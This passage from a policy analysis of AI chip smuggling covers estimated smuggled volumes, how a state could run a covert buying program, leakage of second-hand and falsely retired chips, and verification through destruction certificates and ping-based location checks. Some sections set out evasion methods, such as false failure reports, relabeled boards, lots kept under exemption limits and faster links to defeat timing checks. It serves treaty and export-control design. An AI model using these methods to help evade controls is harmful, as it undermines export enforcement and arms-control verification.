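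Even 1.2 million is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for chips, about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, so another eleven months of smuggling could explain part of the difference. But black-market prices rose in 2026, which makes it doubtful that volume grew so quickly. If the SemiAnalysis figure is right, the detection rate is probably closer to 10 percent than to 25.

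Nvidia has objected to the idea of large-scale smuggling rather than to particular inputs in the estimates. It told reporters that it insists its partners "strictly adhere" to export restrictions, and Grunewald and Fist quote its argument that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, but he had dropped that position by his Senate testimony in December 2026.

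None of these statements includes a competing number. Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since 660,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The same chips would be a third of China's capacity, and roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025.

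## What changes when a state directs the buying

The trade behind these estimates was mostly commercial, with dealers selling smuggled chips to whoever paid. A government equipping a covert program would have money, officials and spies that no dealer has, but it would have to hide its purchases for years. In 2023, before the trade had grown large, researchers forecast what an organized smuggling effort could achieve, and their forecasts appear to have been far too low.

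### The 2023 forecasts

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how many advanced chips "China-linked actors" could smuggle in 2025 if they aimed for large volumes and met no new countermeasures. The term covers everyone from smugglers with the state's tacit approval to state employees. The median estimate is 5,500 chips, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a one in five chance of more than 25,000.

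In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023), Grunewald and Fist expected that a determined effort would bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China. They later described their forecast for 2024 as an even chance of more than 12,500 chips if somebody made a concerted effort.

The later estimates for 2024, 140,000 and 169,000 chips, are 11 to 14 times that figure. For 2025, ChinaTalk's 216,000 and Epoch AI's 280,000 are both above the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval. These are estimates too, but the reported cases also suggest more smuggling than forecast. Three brokers on Epoch AI's list together account for about 9,200 chips. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within three weeks in 2025 would have held up to 14,500 chips, well over twice the forecast for the whole year.

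### Why the forecasts were too low

Grunewald and Aird modeled the same two routes that Grunewald and Fist used in 2025, so their inputs are comparable. The table uses the middle of each range and leaves out the few chips lost on the way.

| Route | 2023 inputs | Chips a year | 2025 inputs | Chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 64 shell companies × 100 chips | 6,400 | 75 dealers × 1,560 chips | 117,000 |
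| Cloud fronts | 2 fronts × 8,000 chips × 80% diverted | 12,800 | 3 fronts × 32,000 chips × 63% diverted | about 60,000 |

(Grunewald and Aird's published median for the first route is only 1,500 chips, which seems low for their own inputs.)

Most of the difference comes from the size of purchases. The two counts in the first row are similar, while the volume per business grew almost sixteenfold. The counts don't measure quite the same thing, because a dealer in China may use several shell companies. Grunewald and Aird reasonably assumed that distributors kept few chips in stock and that anyone who wanted thousands would have to negotiate with Nvidia or a server builder. But one smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives.

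Grunewald and Aird also had unlucky timing. They published on 4 October 2023, when Chinese companies could still import the A800 and H800, and expected almost no smuggling as long as those chips were plentiful. Washington banned both within weeks. Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 operations by early 2024. The ban probably brought many more people into the trade at once, although in principle it should not have affected a forecast that already assumed a serious effort.

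Grunewald and Aird also assumed a small organization. Their cost estimate for the shell-company route includes one to four workers in each transit country and two to ten coordinators in China, or 12 to 50 people for ten countries. The trade that developed had dozens of dealers, each with their own suppliers. Grunewald and Aird also lowered their overall estimate because of a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks.

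They predicted the route more accurately. Their list of ten likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. But they doubted that buying through companies in the United States would be the most promising method, and Hao Global used that method.

The forecasts therefore underestimated what a market could do. They are less informative about a closed network that a government runs for itself, which might more closely resemble the small organization Grunewald and Aird had in mind, though with larger orders.

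### What a state could add

Money would help less than one might expect, because smuggling adds little to the price of a chip. Grunewald and Aird estimate that an operation that only had to break even would add about $4,700 per chip through shell companies and $580 through cloud fronts. A front would cost about $2.4 million a year to run, while the 8,000 H100s it bought would cost $280 million at $35,000 each.

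A government has an advantage because it can pay in advance and wait. It could finance a cloud company for years while the company gained real customers and a clean record with suppliers. An export-enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such an operation could go unnoticed for years. A government could also outbid other buyers when chips are scarce, as they were in China in 2026.

Intelligence services could supply false identities and recruit people inside the companies that sell chips. Grunewald and Aird mention a precedent at Zoom. A security executive in China, whose job included dealing with the Chinese police and intelligence services, allegedly monitored and disrupted calls outside China for them and gave them American users' data. The allegations in the Supermicro case suggest what someone in a similar position at a server builder could do.

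A state also controls its own side of the border. Customs officers usually check incoming goods more strictly than outgoing ones, and Grunewald and Aird note that China has been more eager to police its land borders than its neighbors have. If Beijing wanted the chips, smugglers would only have to get them out of the transit country. Officials could also keep the shipments out of published trade statistics. The comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade data described earlier was possible only because China had recorded the servers as imports. The state could also use diplomatic bags, which customs officers may not open, although it is unclear whether they could carry servers or large volumes.

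A government can absorb the loss of more goods than a dealer can. Grunewald and Aird assume that about 2 percent of chips go missing on the way (range 0.1 to 12 percent). If a government lost a quarter of its shipments, it would have to order about 133,000 chips to receive 100,000. The greater danger is that seizures give investigators leads, as the New Jersey warehouse did. A state could tolerate repeated losses only if it kept its buying networks separate, which would require more brokers and cover companies.

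A state can also try to get chips from the factory instead of the server market. Grunewald and Aird thought large-scale diversion before the point of sale was unlikely, because Nvidia would quickly notice missing goods. A buyer with its own chip design doesn't have to divert anything. Huawei reportedly obtained silicon for its AI chips from TSMC despite US restrictions that had cut it off from such production in 2020, and Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for it. The silicon was enough to provide about as much computing capacity as all the smuggled Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Few states have a company that can design such a chip, and TSMC will presumably be harder to deceive a second time.

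### Stockpiling before an agreement

The easiest time to buy chips for a covert program is before the rules take effect. Buyers in China have some experience with this. Huawei had TSMC make its Ascend 910 chips before the 2020 restrictions, and Chinese companies imported large numbers of A100s before October 2022. In August 2023, two months before the ban on the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Aird interpret this as up to 500,000 A800s, to be delivered in 2023 and 2024. The October ban would have blocked the later deliveries, so buyers who order early still risk losing any chips that don't arrive before a ban.

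Negotiations over a treaty would probably give a state more warning than an export rule does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that finds existing chips and tracks new ones. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100 equivalents (two servers) outside monitored facilities. The proposal would introduce the rules in stages, which may be the only realistic approach but would also give a state time to buy chips.

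A state that bought chips legally before the deadline could leave some of those chips out of its declaration and would not need smugglers. Inspectors might notice the missing chips by comparing the declaration with sales records. Chips that had already been smuggled in would be harder to find, because their sales records name front companies in other countries.

A dishonest government could use the uncertainty about existing stocks to hide chips. If China held 660,000 smuggled H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate, it could declare 400,000 and still be within Epoch AI's interval while hiding 260,000. Even legally imported chips are hard to count. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of the number of A100s in China in May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and the other of 200,000.

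The Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, since many Chinese companies keep Nvidia hardware off their books. An incomplete declaration could therefore be an honest mistake, and inspectors who found undeclared servers would have trouble proving that the omission was deliberate. If the government later wanted a covert program, it could buy or requisition these servers at home, with no new shipments for foreign investigators to notice.

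Even a small secret stock of chips could matter. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed for 8-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the limit in about 28 hours. Newer chips would be faster, but a program whose rivals obeyed such a limit wouldn't need the newest ones.

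### What secrecy would cost

The Chinese market works partly because it is open. Dealers can advertise, buyers can compare offers, and both can try someone else if a deal fails. A government that wanted to hide its interest could still buy from dealers through intermediaries, but if it bought tens of thousands of chips, prices would rise and dealers would talk. If a treaty made the trade illegal at home, the advertisements would disappear.

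The program would have to rely on fewer people, whom it had vetted. One reviewer of Grunewald and Aird's study suggested that competent managers willing to run a front company might be hard to find. Grunewald and Aird doubted that this would hold smugglers back much. They seem right if the program needs only one or two front companies, but less so if it needs twenty.

Every additional person could also defect. Grunewald and Aird's cloud route requires 2 to 15 coordinators in China, plus 1 to 6 liaisons and 5 to 40 employees for each front, so two fronts would involve between 14 and 107 people. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* per year of revealing the scheme, the chance that at least one reveals it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. With an invented value of 0.5 percent for *p*, the risk over three years is 19 percent with 14 people and 80 percent with 107. The true risk depends on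 how many of them know about the scheme, and most employees of a front would not need to know.

Rewards could make defection more attractive. Grunewald and Fist propose paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, with 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. They think several of the known smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant could have earned $20 million to $60 million. By comparison, Grunewald and Aird assume an average salary of $32,000 for a smuggling coordinator. But a penalty is much harder to collect from a foreign government than from an American company, so a treaty would need another source of money for rewards.

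A covert program also has to be choosier than a dealer, because training one large model takes thousands of similar servers and the fast networking to connect them. In 2023 someone involved in a large Nvidia order told Grunewald and Aird that networking chips were scarcer than the accelerators. Buying complete servers solves part of the problem, but a few hundred A100s from one dealer and some B200s from another still don't make a good training cluster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many a single developer can concentrate. Mixed hardware is less of a handicap for running trained models or many small experiments.

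Foreign intelligence agencies would take more interest in a government project than in a dealer with 200 chips. After talking to experts, Grunewald and Aird had the impression that BIS relies partly on tips from industry, while other US departments are more likely to open investigations based on intelligence. They expected those departments to give BIS substantial support in any large chip-smuggling case.

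Once the chips were in place, a state could hide their use fairly well. According to Grunewald and Fist, researchers could document the smuggling of ordinary chips for Russia's war because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware, but nobody collects servers from Chinese data centers. They add that BIS, with its current resources, would struggle to discover smuggled chips in a state-backed military project.

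### Toleration and direction in China

A government tolerates smuggling if it knows about the trade and lets it continue. It directs smuggling if it places the orders, pays for them or tells the smugglers what to bring. The evidence that China tolerates smuggling is strong. Resale is legal there, dealers advertise openly, and customs officers recorded billions of dollars' worth of servers from Malaysia. China can restrict Nvidia imports, as it did with the H20 in 2025. Some smugglers presumably deceive Chinese customs, but that can't explain a market that reporters could find online.

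State bodies also use smuggled chips, and most of the universities and research institutes that C4ADS identified have ties to the government and the defense industry. But an institute that orders four A100s from a local supplier is an ordinary black-market customer. Researchers learned of these purchases from procurement records, which a government running a secret program would be unlikely to leave accessible.

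There is little evidence that a state directs the buying. In October 2023, CNAS considered independent entrepreneurs a more important force in the trade than state-backed networks, and most of what has become public since fits that view. The exceptions are the FBI official's allegation that Earthmade's owner sold technology to the Chinese government, Shao's links to military suppliers, and the reported suspicion about Megaspeed's former head. None of them shows that a ministry or intelligence service ordered the chips. But a professional operation would be the least likely to end up in an indictment, so the public record can't rule one out.

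This affects how well the Chinese figures apply to state-directed buying. They show how many chips can reach a country whose government leaves smugglers alone, and they include little of what a government could add. They also come from smugglers who hardly had to hide within China.

### Russia's purchase through an Indian company

Russia is a useful second case because it had a much smaller AI industry and was under far broader sanctions. Grunewald and Fist put the six-month purchase through an Indian pharmaceutical company at nearly 9,000 AI chips, while AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts it at more than 8,000. At eight chips per server, 9,000 chips would fill about 1,100 servers.

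If deliveries had continued at that rate for a year, this one channel would have brought in about 18,000 chips, more than the median Grunewald and Aird gave for all the cloud fronts in their scenario. The cover also resembles one they had suggested, since they listed biotech companies among the plausible disguises and India among the transit countries.

Russia could build on its earlier smuggling experience. Between 2008 and 2014, one network supplied companies linked to its military with more than $65 million worth of sensitive non-AI chips. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, shipments of American chips to Russia from mainland China and Hong Kong rose from $51 million in 2021 to about $570 million in 2022. Iran and North Korea have also smuggled goods for their nuclear programs. A government that already runs such networks for weapons parts can presumably use them to get AI chips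 too.

Still, the Indian deal, like the Chinese cases, doesn't prove that a state directed the buying. A private Russian company could have used the same intermediary. The deal is evidence that a sanctioned country can get several thousand chips quickly, but because it became public, it is much weaker evidence that a country can do so in secret.

### An illustration based on the 2025 flow

This calculation assumes that a covert program could obtain between 10 and 50 percent of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. These shares are illustrative, and no study has measured them. The low and high columns use the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval.

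| Share the program obtains | Low estimate of the flow | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19,000 H100e | 48,000 H100e | 129,000 H100e |
| 25% | 47,000 | 120,000 | 322,000 |
| 50% | 95,000 | 240,000 | 645,000 |

Assuming Epoch AI's 2025 mix of chips, the median column ranges from 28,000 to 140,000 chips, or 3,500 to 17,500 servers. At $31,000 per chip, they would cost $0.9 billion to $4.3 billion, and perhaps twice as much on the black market. Each year's purchases would be between about a third and 1.7 times the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

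By one estimate that Grunewald and Aird cite, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. That is roughly 8,000 H100e, less than half of the smallest entry in the table. CSIS puts xAI's newer cluster in Memphis at around 100,000 GPUs and expects American developers to move toward 300,000 to 500,000. On the median estimate, a program that received 10 percent of the flow would need about two years to collect 100,000 H100e, and one that received half would need five months.

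The 10 percent case allows for a program that buys only through a few trusted people. Epoch AI assumes that 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass dealers and brokers, which would be about 86,000 H100e in 2025. The government would have to take over many existing brokers or outbid most of their customers to get half the flow. It could conceivably get more than half, because its money and insiders might increase the total. It could also get less than 10 percent if it insisted on identical servers or lost a major front company early.

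The flow itself may also have changed since 2025, because the November 2026 licensing rule blocked the simplest route through Southeast Asia.

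## Retired and second-hand accelerators as a source

A covert program that cannot get enough new servers could buy used ones. Data centers replace many accelerators while they still work, and the old machines often go to dealers who have no contact with Nvidia. The share that reaches forbidden buyers is unknown, but prices and failure rates allow a rough estimate of how much this source could add.

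### What owners do with old chips

Owners can move old chips to less demanding work, such as running small models, or rent them out at a lower price. They can also trade in the server for credit toward a new one, or sell it to a broker or an equipment-disposal firm, which erases the drives, tests the machine and finds a buyer. Repairers take components from dead boards, and recyclers shred what is left.

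In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 V100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, using only second-hand parts, and ran it for a year. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100.

One estimate puts a chip's first period of service at about three years, in line with the usual warranty. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-center GPUs in 2023, so on that schedule millions of chips would leave their first owners around 2026. Three years may be too short, though. WhiteFiber's *Understanding GPU Lifecycle*, a vendor's blog post, says IBM and Google still rent out the P100, a chip from 2016. If owners keep their chips for six years, most of those sold in 2023 won't reach the second-hand market until 2029.

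The table shows the used prices that Cao and colleagues give for March 2026, with H100e calculated from each chip's 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Used price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $60 | 0.126 | about $475 |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | 0.315 | about $6,000 |
| A100, 80 GB | $5,800 | 0.315 | about $18,400 |
| H100 | $18,500 | 1 | $18,500 |

The 40 GB A100 cost $12,000 at launch, so it had lost 84 percent of its value in under six years. Cao and colleagues fitted its price to the curve P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, *t* is the chip's age in months, and τ and β are constants. A β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it ages. For the A100, they found a β of 4.66 and a τ of 61.7 months. Extending the curve by a year gives a price of about $280 in March 2027, which is hard to believe.

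Demand can easily drive up the price of older accelerators. The price of an A100 server in China tripled within months, to as much as $86,000 in June 2026. Outside China, eight used A100s cost between $15,000 and $46,000 in March, depending on their memory. Even after paying for the rest of the server, a smuggler could have made a good profit on retired machines.

### Export rules and repeated resale

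US export limits depend on a chip's performance, whatever its age, so a used A100 needs the same license as a new one. The V100 has a total processing performance of 2,000, far below the main limit of 4,800, so it should be much easier to trade legally.

Foreign resellers must follow the same export rules for used chips as for new ones. But a sale inside the United States needs no export license, so a broker could buy old servers from an American data center and sell them to a front company in the same city.

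A chip becomes harder to trace with every resale. The server builder has a record of the first buyer, but later owners have little reason to contact the builder once the warranty has run out. A dealer may split a batch among several customers or move the modules into other servers. To follow the chip, an investigator needs records from every owner, some of whom may be abroad or out of business. If, for illustration, each seller had an 80 percent chance of keeping a usable record, the chance of an unbroken trail would be 51 percent after three sales and 33 percent after five.

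Grunewald and Fist drafted a reporting rule for BIS that would help with large sales. The previous owner would have to report each chip's serial number, its new owner and location, and whether anyone had declared it lost. But the rule would apply only to transfers that involve a foreign party or place, and only when more than 100 chips move within three months. An owner could sell 100 A100s abroad every quarter without reporting any of them, for a total of 400 a year, as many as the Janford group allegedly delivered in total.

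### How often chips really fail

An owner could also claim that a working chip has failed, then sell it or move it to a secret site. To judge such claims, inspectors would need to know how often chips fail.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on replacement rates. It covers Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Delta's operators replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. That is six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years, or 0.45 percent a year.

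The rate is based on only six cases, so its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.16 to 0.97 percent. Delta's chips were busy only 40 to 50 percent of the time on average, so chips that a company runs around the clock may fail more often. In the second-hand V100 cluster, one of 128 chips (0.8 percent) failed in a year, but the builders had stress-tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

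A dishonest owner could cite much higher figures. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. Chinese repairers say that chips run for two to five years before needing repair. Neither figure measures how many chips are beyond use, because IBM's covers all kinds of hardware and the repairers return most of the chips they receive to service.

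Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and discards 450 failed ones a year. It could report 970 failures a year, the top of the interval from Delta, and hide 520 working chips without looking unusual. If inspectors accepted 2 percent a month as a normal rate of chip loss, it could hide more than 23,000 a year.

The company could produce genuine error logs for the chips it hides. Delta had more than 16,000 critical GPU errors during the study, but its operators replaced only six chips. A reset or reboot clears most such errors, so a log with many errors is poor evidence that a chip is dead.

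False reports of scrapping could hide many more chips than false reports of failure. Companies retire whole generations of chips at once for business reasons, so inspectors have no normal scrapping rate to check reports against. If a company says it shredded 20,000 obsolete A100s last year, inspectors need evidence of the shredding itself.

### How much capacity could leak

The yearly leak from retirement is a simple product:

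H100e leaked per year = chips retired × share that leaks × H100e per chip

Suppose owners retire one million A100s a year and 5 percent of them reach a covert program. The program would gain about 16,000 H100e a year (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.315). Both inputs are assumptions, though 5 percent is not far above Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips equal about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Used chips might be diverted more often than new ones because they are harder to trace, or less often because buyers prefer newer models.

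| Chips retired in a year | 1% leaks | 5% leaks | 20% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million A100s | 3,150 H100e | 15,750 | 63,000 |
| 1 million H100s | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

A supply of 16,000 H100e would be only about 3 percent of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The two amounts overlap, because some of the A100s on the Chinese black market were probably second-hand already. Still, 16,000 H100e would mean 50,000 A100s, twice as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. At half their peak 16-bit speed, the 50,000 chips would need about 36 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

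The leak will grow as owners retire newer chips. At the same 5 percent leak rate, one million retired H100s would yield 50,000 H100e, about as much as a program would get from a tenth of the chips smuggled in 2025.

Leaked chips also accumulate. If a program receives 15,750 H100e a year and loses a share *d* of its stock each year, its stock after *T* years is 15,750 × (1 − (1 − *d*)ᵀ) / *d*. After five years, it has about 78,000 H100e at Delta's loss rate of 0.45 percent and about 64,000 at a loss rate of 10 percent, so wear matters much less than the number of chips that leak.

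### Would a covert program want old chips?

Older chips need more electricity and space for the same output. Measurements by Cao and colleagues imply that A100s use nearly twice as much electricity as H100s, and about 2.4 times as much as B200s, to produce the same output from a 70-billion-parameter model. A site with 16,000 H100s draws up to 20 megawatts, and A100s with the same output would draw roughly 37. A bigger power supply costs more and makes a secret site easier to find.

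The H100e unit can also be misleading for old chips. The 128 V100s add up to about 16 H100e, but with the 70-billion-parameter model they produced only 1,512 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 19,885 for eight H100s. That is less than a twentieth of the H100s' output per H100e. With a small model, the V100s reached about half the H100's output per H100e. Eight A100s count as only 2.5 H100e, but they produced 43 percent as much as eight H100s on the large model. On this evidence, A100s would be a good purchase for a program, but V100s would be of little use for large models, however cheap they are.

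Missing network equipment is a serious problem for training but matters less for running models. Cao and colleagues wrote software that gives each chip its own part of the model and passes the results to the next chip, so each link carries only about 3 gigabytes a second. They did not test training. A program could avoid both missing networks and mixed chip models by buying a complete retired cluster, but few owners have one to sell, and the deal would be harder to disguise.

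Used chips have considerable advantages for a covert program. At March 2026 prices, 50,000 used A100s would cost between $95 million and $290 million, provided the order itself did not raise prices, while servers with 16,000 new H100s would cost about $500 million. The maker's sales records would list the companies that legitimately bought the used chips years earlier. Older chips also lack some of the security features that verification schemes rely on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the share of chips with such features to rise as owners replace their hardware, but a covert program could buy the old chips those owners sell.

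A program would probably prefer new servers if it could get enough of them. Used A100s make more sense as a supplement, for example to run finished models or small experiments while the best chips do the training. They would matter more if controls on new chips worked well.

### Verified destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that when an owner declares a chip broken or obsolete, officials should verify its disposal, much as they do for chemical or nuclear materials. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty body had certified their destruction, and nobody could destroy a chip without supervision. Owners would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before transferring a chip, and they would need permission to salvage or resell components.

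The main strength of this rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the owner, who must account for any missing chip that has no certificate. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency can report a state when it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that the state diverted anything.

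The rule also removes an incentive to lie about chip failures. The draft treaty would cap chip production but allow for replacing aging chips. If inspectors took an owner's word that a chip had failed, the owner could keep it and receive a new one.

Inspectors would still have to make sure that the right chip goes into the shredder. They can use attestation to identify a working chip if it is recent enough, but for a dead chip they would have to rely on the serial number, and the Supermicro case showed how easily smugglers can move a label. An owner could buy dead boards from a repair shop, relabel them and destroy them in place of good ones. To prevent this, inspectors could record markings on the silicon package when the chip is new and check them before destruction, but that would take more work per chip than scanning a label.

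Someone could also divert chips from the facility that is supposed to destroy them. A method used in nuclear inspections might help prevent this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how operators of nuclear facilities must declare when they receive certain materials and then hold them for a set time, during which inspectors can arrive at short notice. A shredding company could do the same with each delivery of chips, so inspectors would not have to watch every machine all day. If owners retired a million chips a year, inspectors would have to account for about 2,700 a day, and random checks would be the only affordable method.

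Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice, which could catch false claims earlier. An owner who had secretly sold a chip could reply that it had failed and gone to a recycler, so the method works best if every disposal already requires a certificate.

Legitimate owners would object to losing resale income while they waited for approval, and to a strict salvage rule that would waste usable memory and circuit boards. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list verified decommissioning among the "wicked" problems of AI policy, which have no clean technical solution.

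The exemption for small lots is another weakness. Scher and colleagues justify their limit of 16 H100e for unmonitored chips partly on the grounds that 16 new H100s cost about $500,000 and few individuals own that many. But the 128 second-hand V100s come to just over 16 H100e, and by March 2026 that cluster cost about $22,000 to build. An unmonitored lot could contain 50 used A100s, so a program could collect 50,000 of them from 1,000 lots. The draft forbids combining lots, but inspectors could enforce this only if they noticed the purchases.

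### Buying chips back

Governments could instead pay owners to hand in their old chips. Scher and colleagues do not propose a general buy-back, but they note that the US government could seize private chips under eminent domain if it paid fair compensation. A voluntary program would be less confrontational and would give owners a reason to bring in chips that inspectors don't know about.

A government buyback would also be expensive for what it prevents. Buying one million A100s would cost $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion at March 2026 prices. If only 5 percent of them would otherwise have reached a covert program, the government would pay $120,000 to $370,000 for each H100e it kept out. It could recover some of the cost by using the chips in monitored data centers.

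A covert buyer could also outbid the government. Chinese buyers were paying up to $86,000 for an A100 server in June 2026, and matching such prices for every seller would cost far more than the estimate above. At a fixed price per chip, owners would hand in their broken chips first and keep the working ones. Paying only for chips that pass a test would prevent this, but owners would then have no reason to hand in broken boards, which a smuggler could use as substitutes. A buy-back would therefore work better alongside mandatory destruction certificates than as a replacement for them.

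## How response delays can verify a chip's location

Inspectors can visit only a few of the places where exported chips are supposed to be. A cheaper first check is to send a chip a message over the internet and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, which is often enough to rule out a whole country. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification.

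### The exchange between server and chip

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with a secret key that its owner can't read out. The exchange has four steps:

1. The landmark server generates a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the challenge, meaning that it uses its secret key to compute a value that no other device could produce.
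3. The chip sends back the signed reply, and the server records how long the exchange took.
4. The server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has on file for that chip.

If the challenge were predictable, an owner could have a chip in China sign it in advance and store the reply on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would return it at once. If the reply didn't have to be signed, the computer in Malaysia could answer without the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a version in which the chip starts the exchange, and says that the choice of which side starts could affect security.

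### What a fast reply proves

Suppose the exchange takes a time *T*, the chip needs at least a time *p* to sign, and signals travel no faster than *v*. The signal then spent at most *T* − *p* on its way. It had to cover the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Every other delay makes *T* longer. Data waits at busy routers, cables follow indirect routes, and the chip may have other work to finish. A late reply therefore proves little, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a slow connection. An early reply is much stronger evidence that the chip is nearby, because the owner of a distant chip can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

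Because delays only add time, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If one reply in five is fast enough to rule out China, and the delays are independent, twenty attempts give a 98.8 percent chance of at least one such reply.

The weak point in the formula is *p*, the signing time. If inspectors assume that signing takes 3 milliseconds (ms) and the chip can do it in 1, the calculated limit is 200 km too short. Setting *p* to zero avoids this mistake but makes the test useless for a chip that signs slowly, because a signing time of 50 ms would put the limit at 5,000 km or more. Inspectors therefore need a reliable minimum signing time for each chip model.

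### A chip declared in Kuala Lumpur

A chip's owner might declare it in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark server in Singapore, while inspectors suspect it is near Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip from the server takes at least 3.1 ms to Kuala Lumpur and at least 26 ms to Hong Kong, plus the time the chip needs to sign its reply.

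If the reply arrives after 10 ms and signing takes at least 2 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km from Singapore. It can't be near Hong Kong or anywhere in mainland China, because even Hainan, the island province in the far south, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fiber, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 km per millisecond), so a determined smuggler could use a radio link to speed up the replies. Cautious inspectors would therefore use the vacuum speed, which raises the limit in this example from 800 to 1,200 km. This still rules out Hong Kong, because a round trip there would take at least 17.3 ms at that speed.

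| Reply time minus signing time | Limit in fiber | Limit in a vacuum | Could the chip be near Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Even the 8 ms reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because it could also be in Singapore or on Sumatra. A second landmark server, in Kuala Lumpur, could narrow this down. If the chip answers that server with only 1 ms of travel time, it is within 100 km of the city, or 150 km by the vacuum limit.

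### How precise the check has to be

IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still needs research, and showing that it is not in a restricted country, which is much easier. It thinks a solution to the second problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, reportedly gives a best case of about 20 miles, or 32 km. A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond.

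An accuracy of 32 km is ample for telling Malaysia from China, but not for telling a data center in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, just across the strait. It is also harder to rule out a country when the chip is near its border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark server there would have to get a reply with less than 0.9 ms of travel time to exclude China by the vacuum limit. A server in Singapore could never exclude China for a chip in Hanoi, however good the connection.

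A treaty would often require more precise location checks than export controls do. American officials want to know whether a chip is in China at all. Treaty inspectors would want to know whether it is still in a declared data center or whether the host government has moved it to a secret site in the same city. Moving a chip 20 km changes the shortest possible reply time by at most 0.2 ms, a difference that ordinary network delays can easily hide.

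Response delays can reveal when some chips have been moved. IAPS suggests recording a chip's usual reply time and investigating if it suddenly changes. The cause may be harmless, such as a new cable route, so a change would justify questions and perhaps an inspection.

### Comparison with satellites and inspections

Satellite positioning is far more precise, but the owner controls the equipment that reports the position. The accuracy figures in the first three rows of the table come from IAPS.

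| Method | Accuracy | What it requires | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Satellite signals, which often don't reach indoors | Fake signals from equipment costing about $200 |
| Cell towers and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Usually an extra antenna | False signals or reports |
| Reply times | 10 to 1,000 km | Landmark servers and a signing key in the chip | Faster links, or theft of the key |
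| On-site inspection | The exact rack | Staff and access to the building | Replicas, moved labels or borrowed servers |

IAPS considers the first two methods good enough for owners who badly want to avoid being caught, such as a closely supervised international company. It advises against relying on them alone when the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

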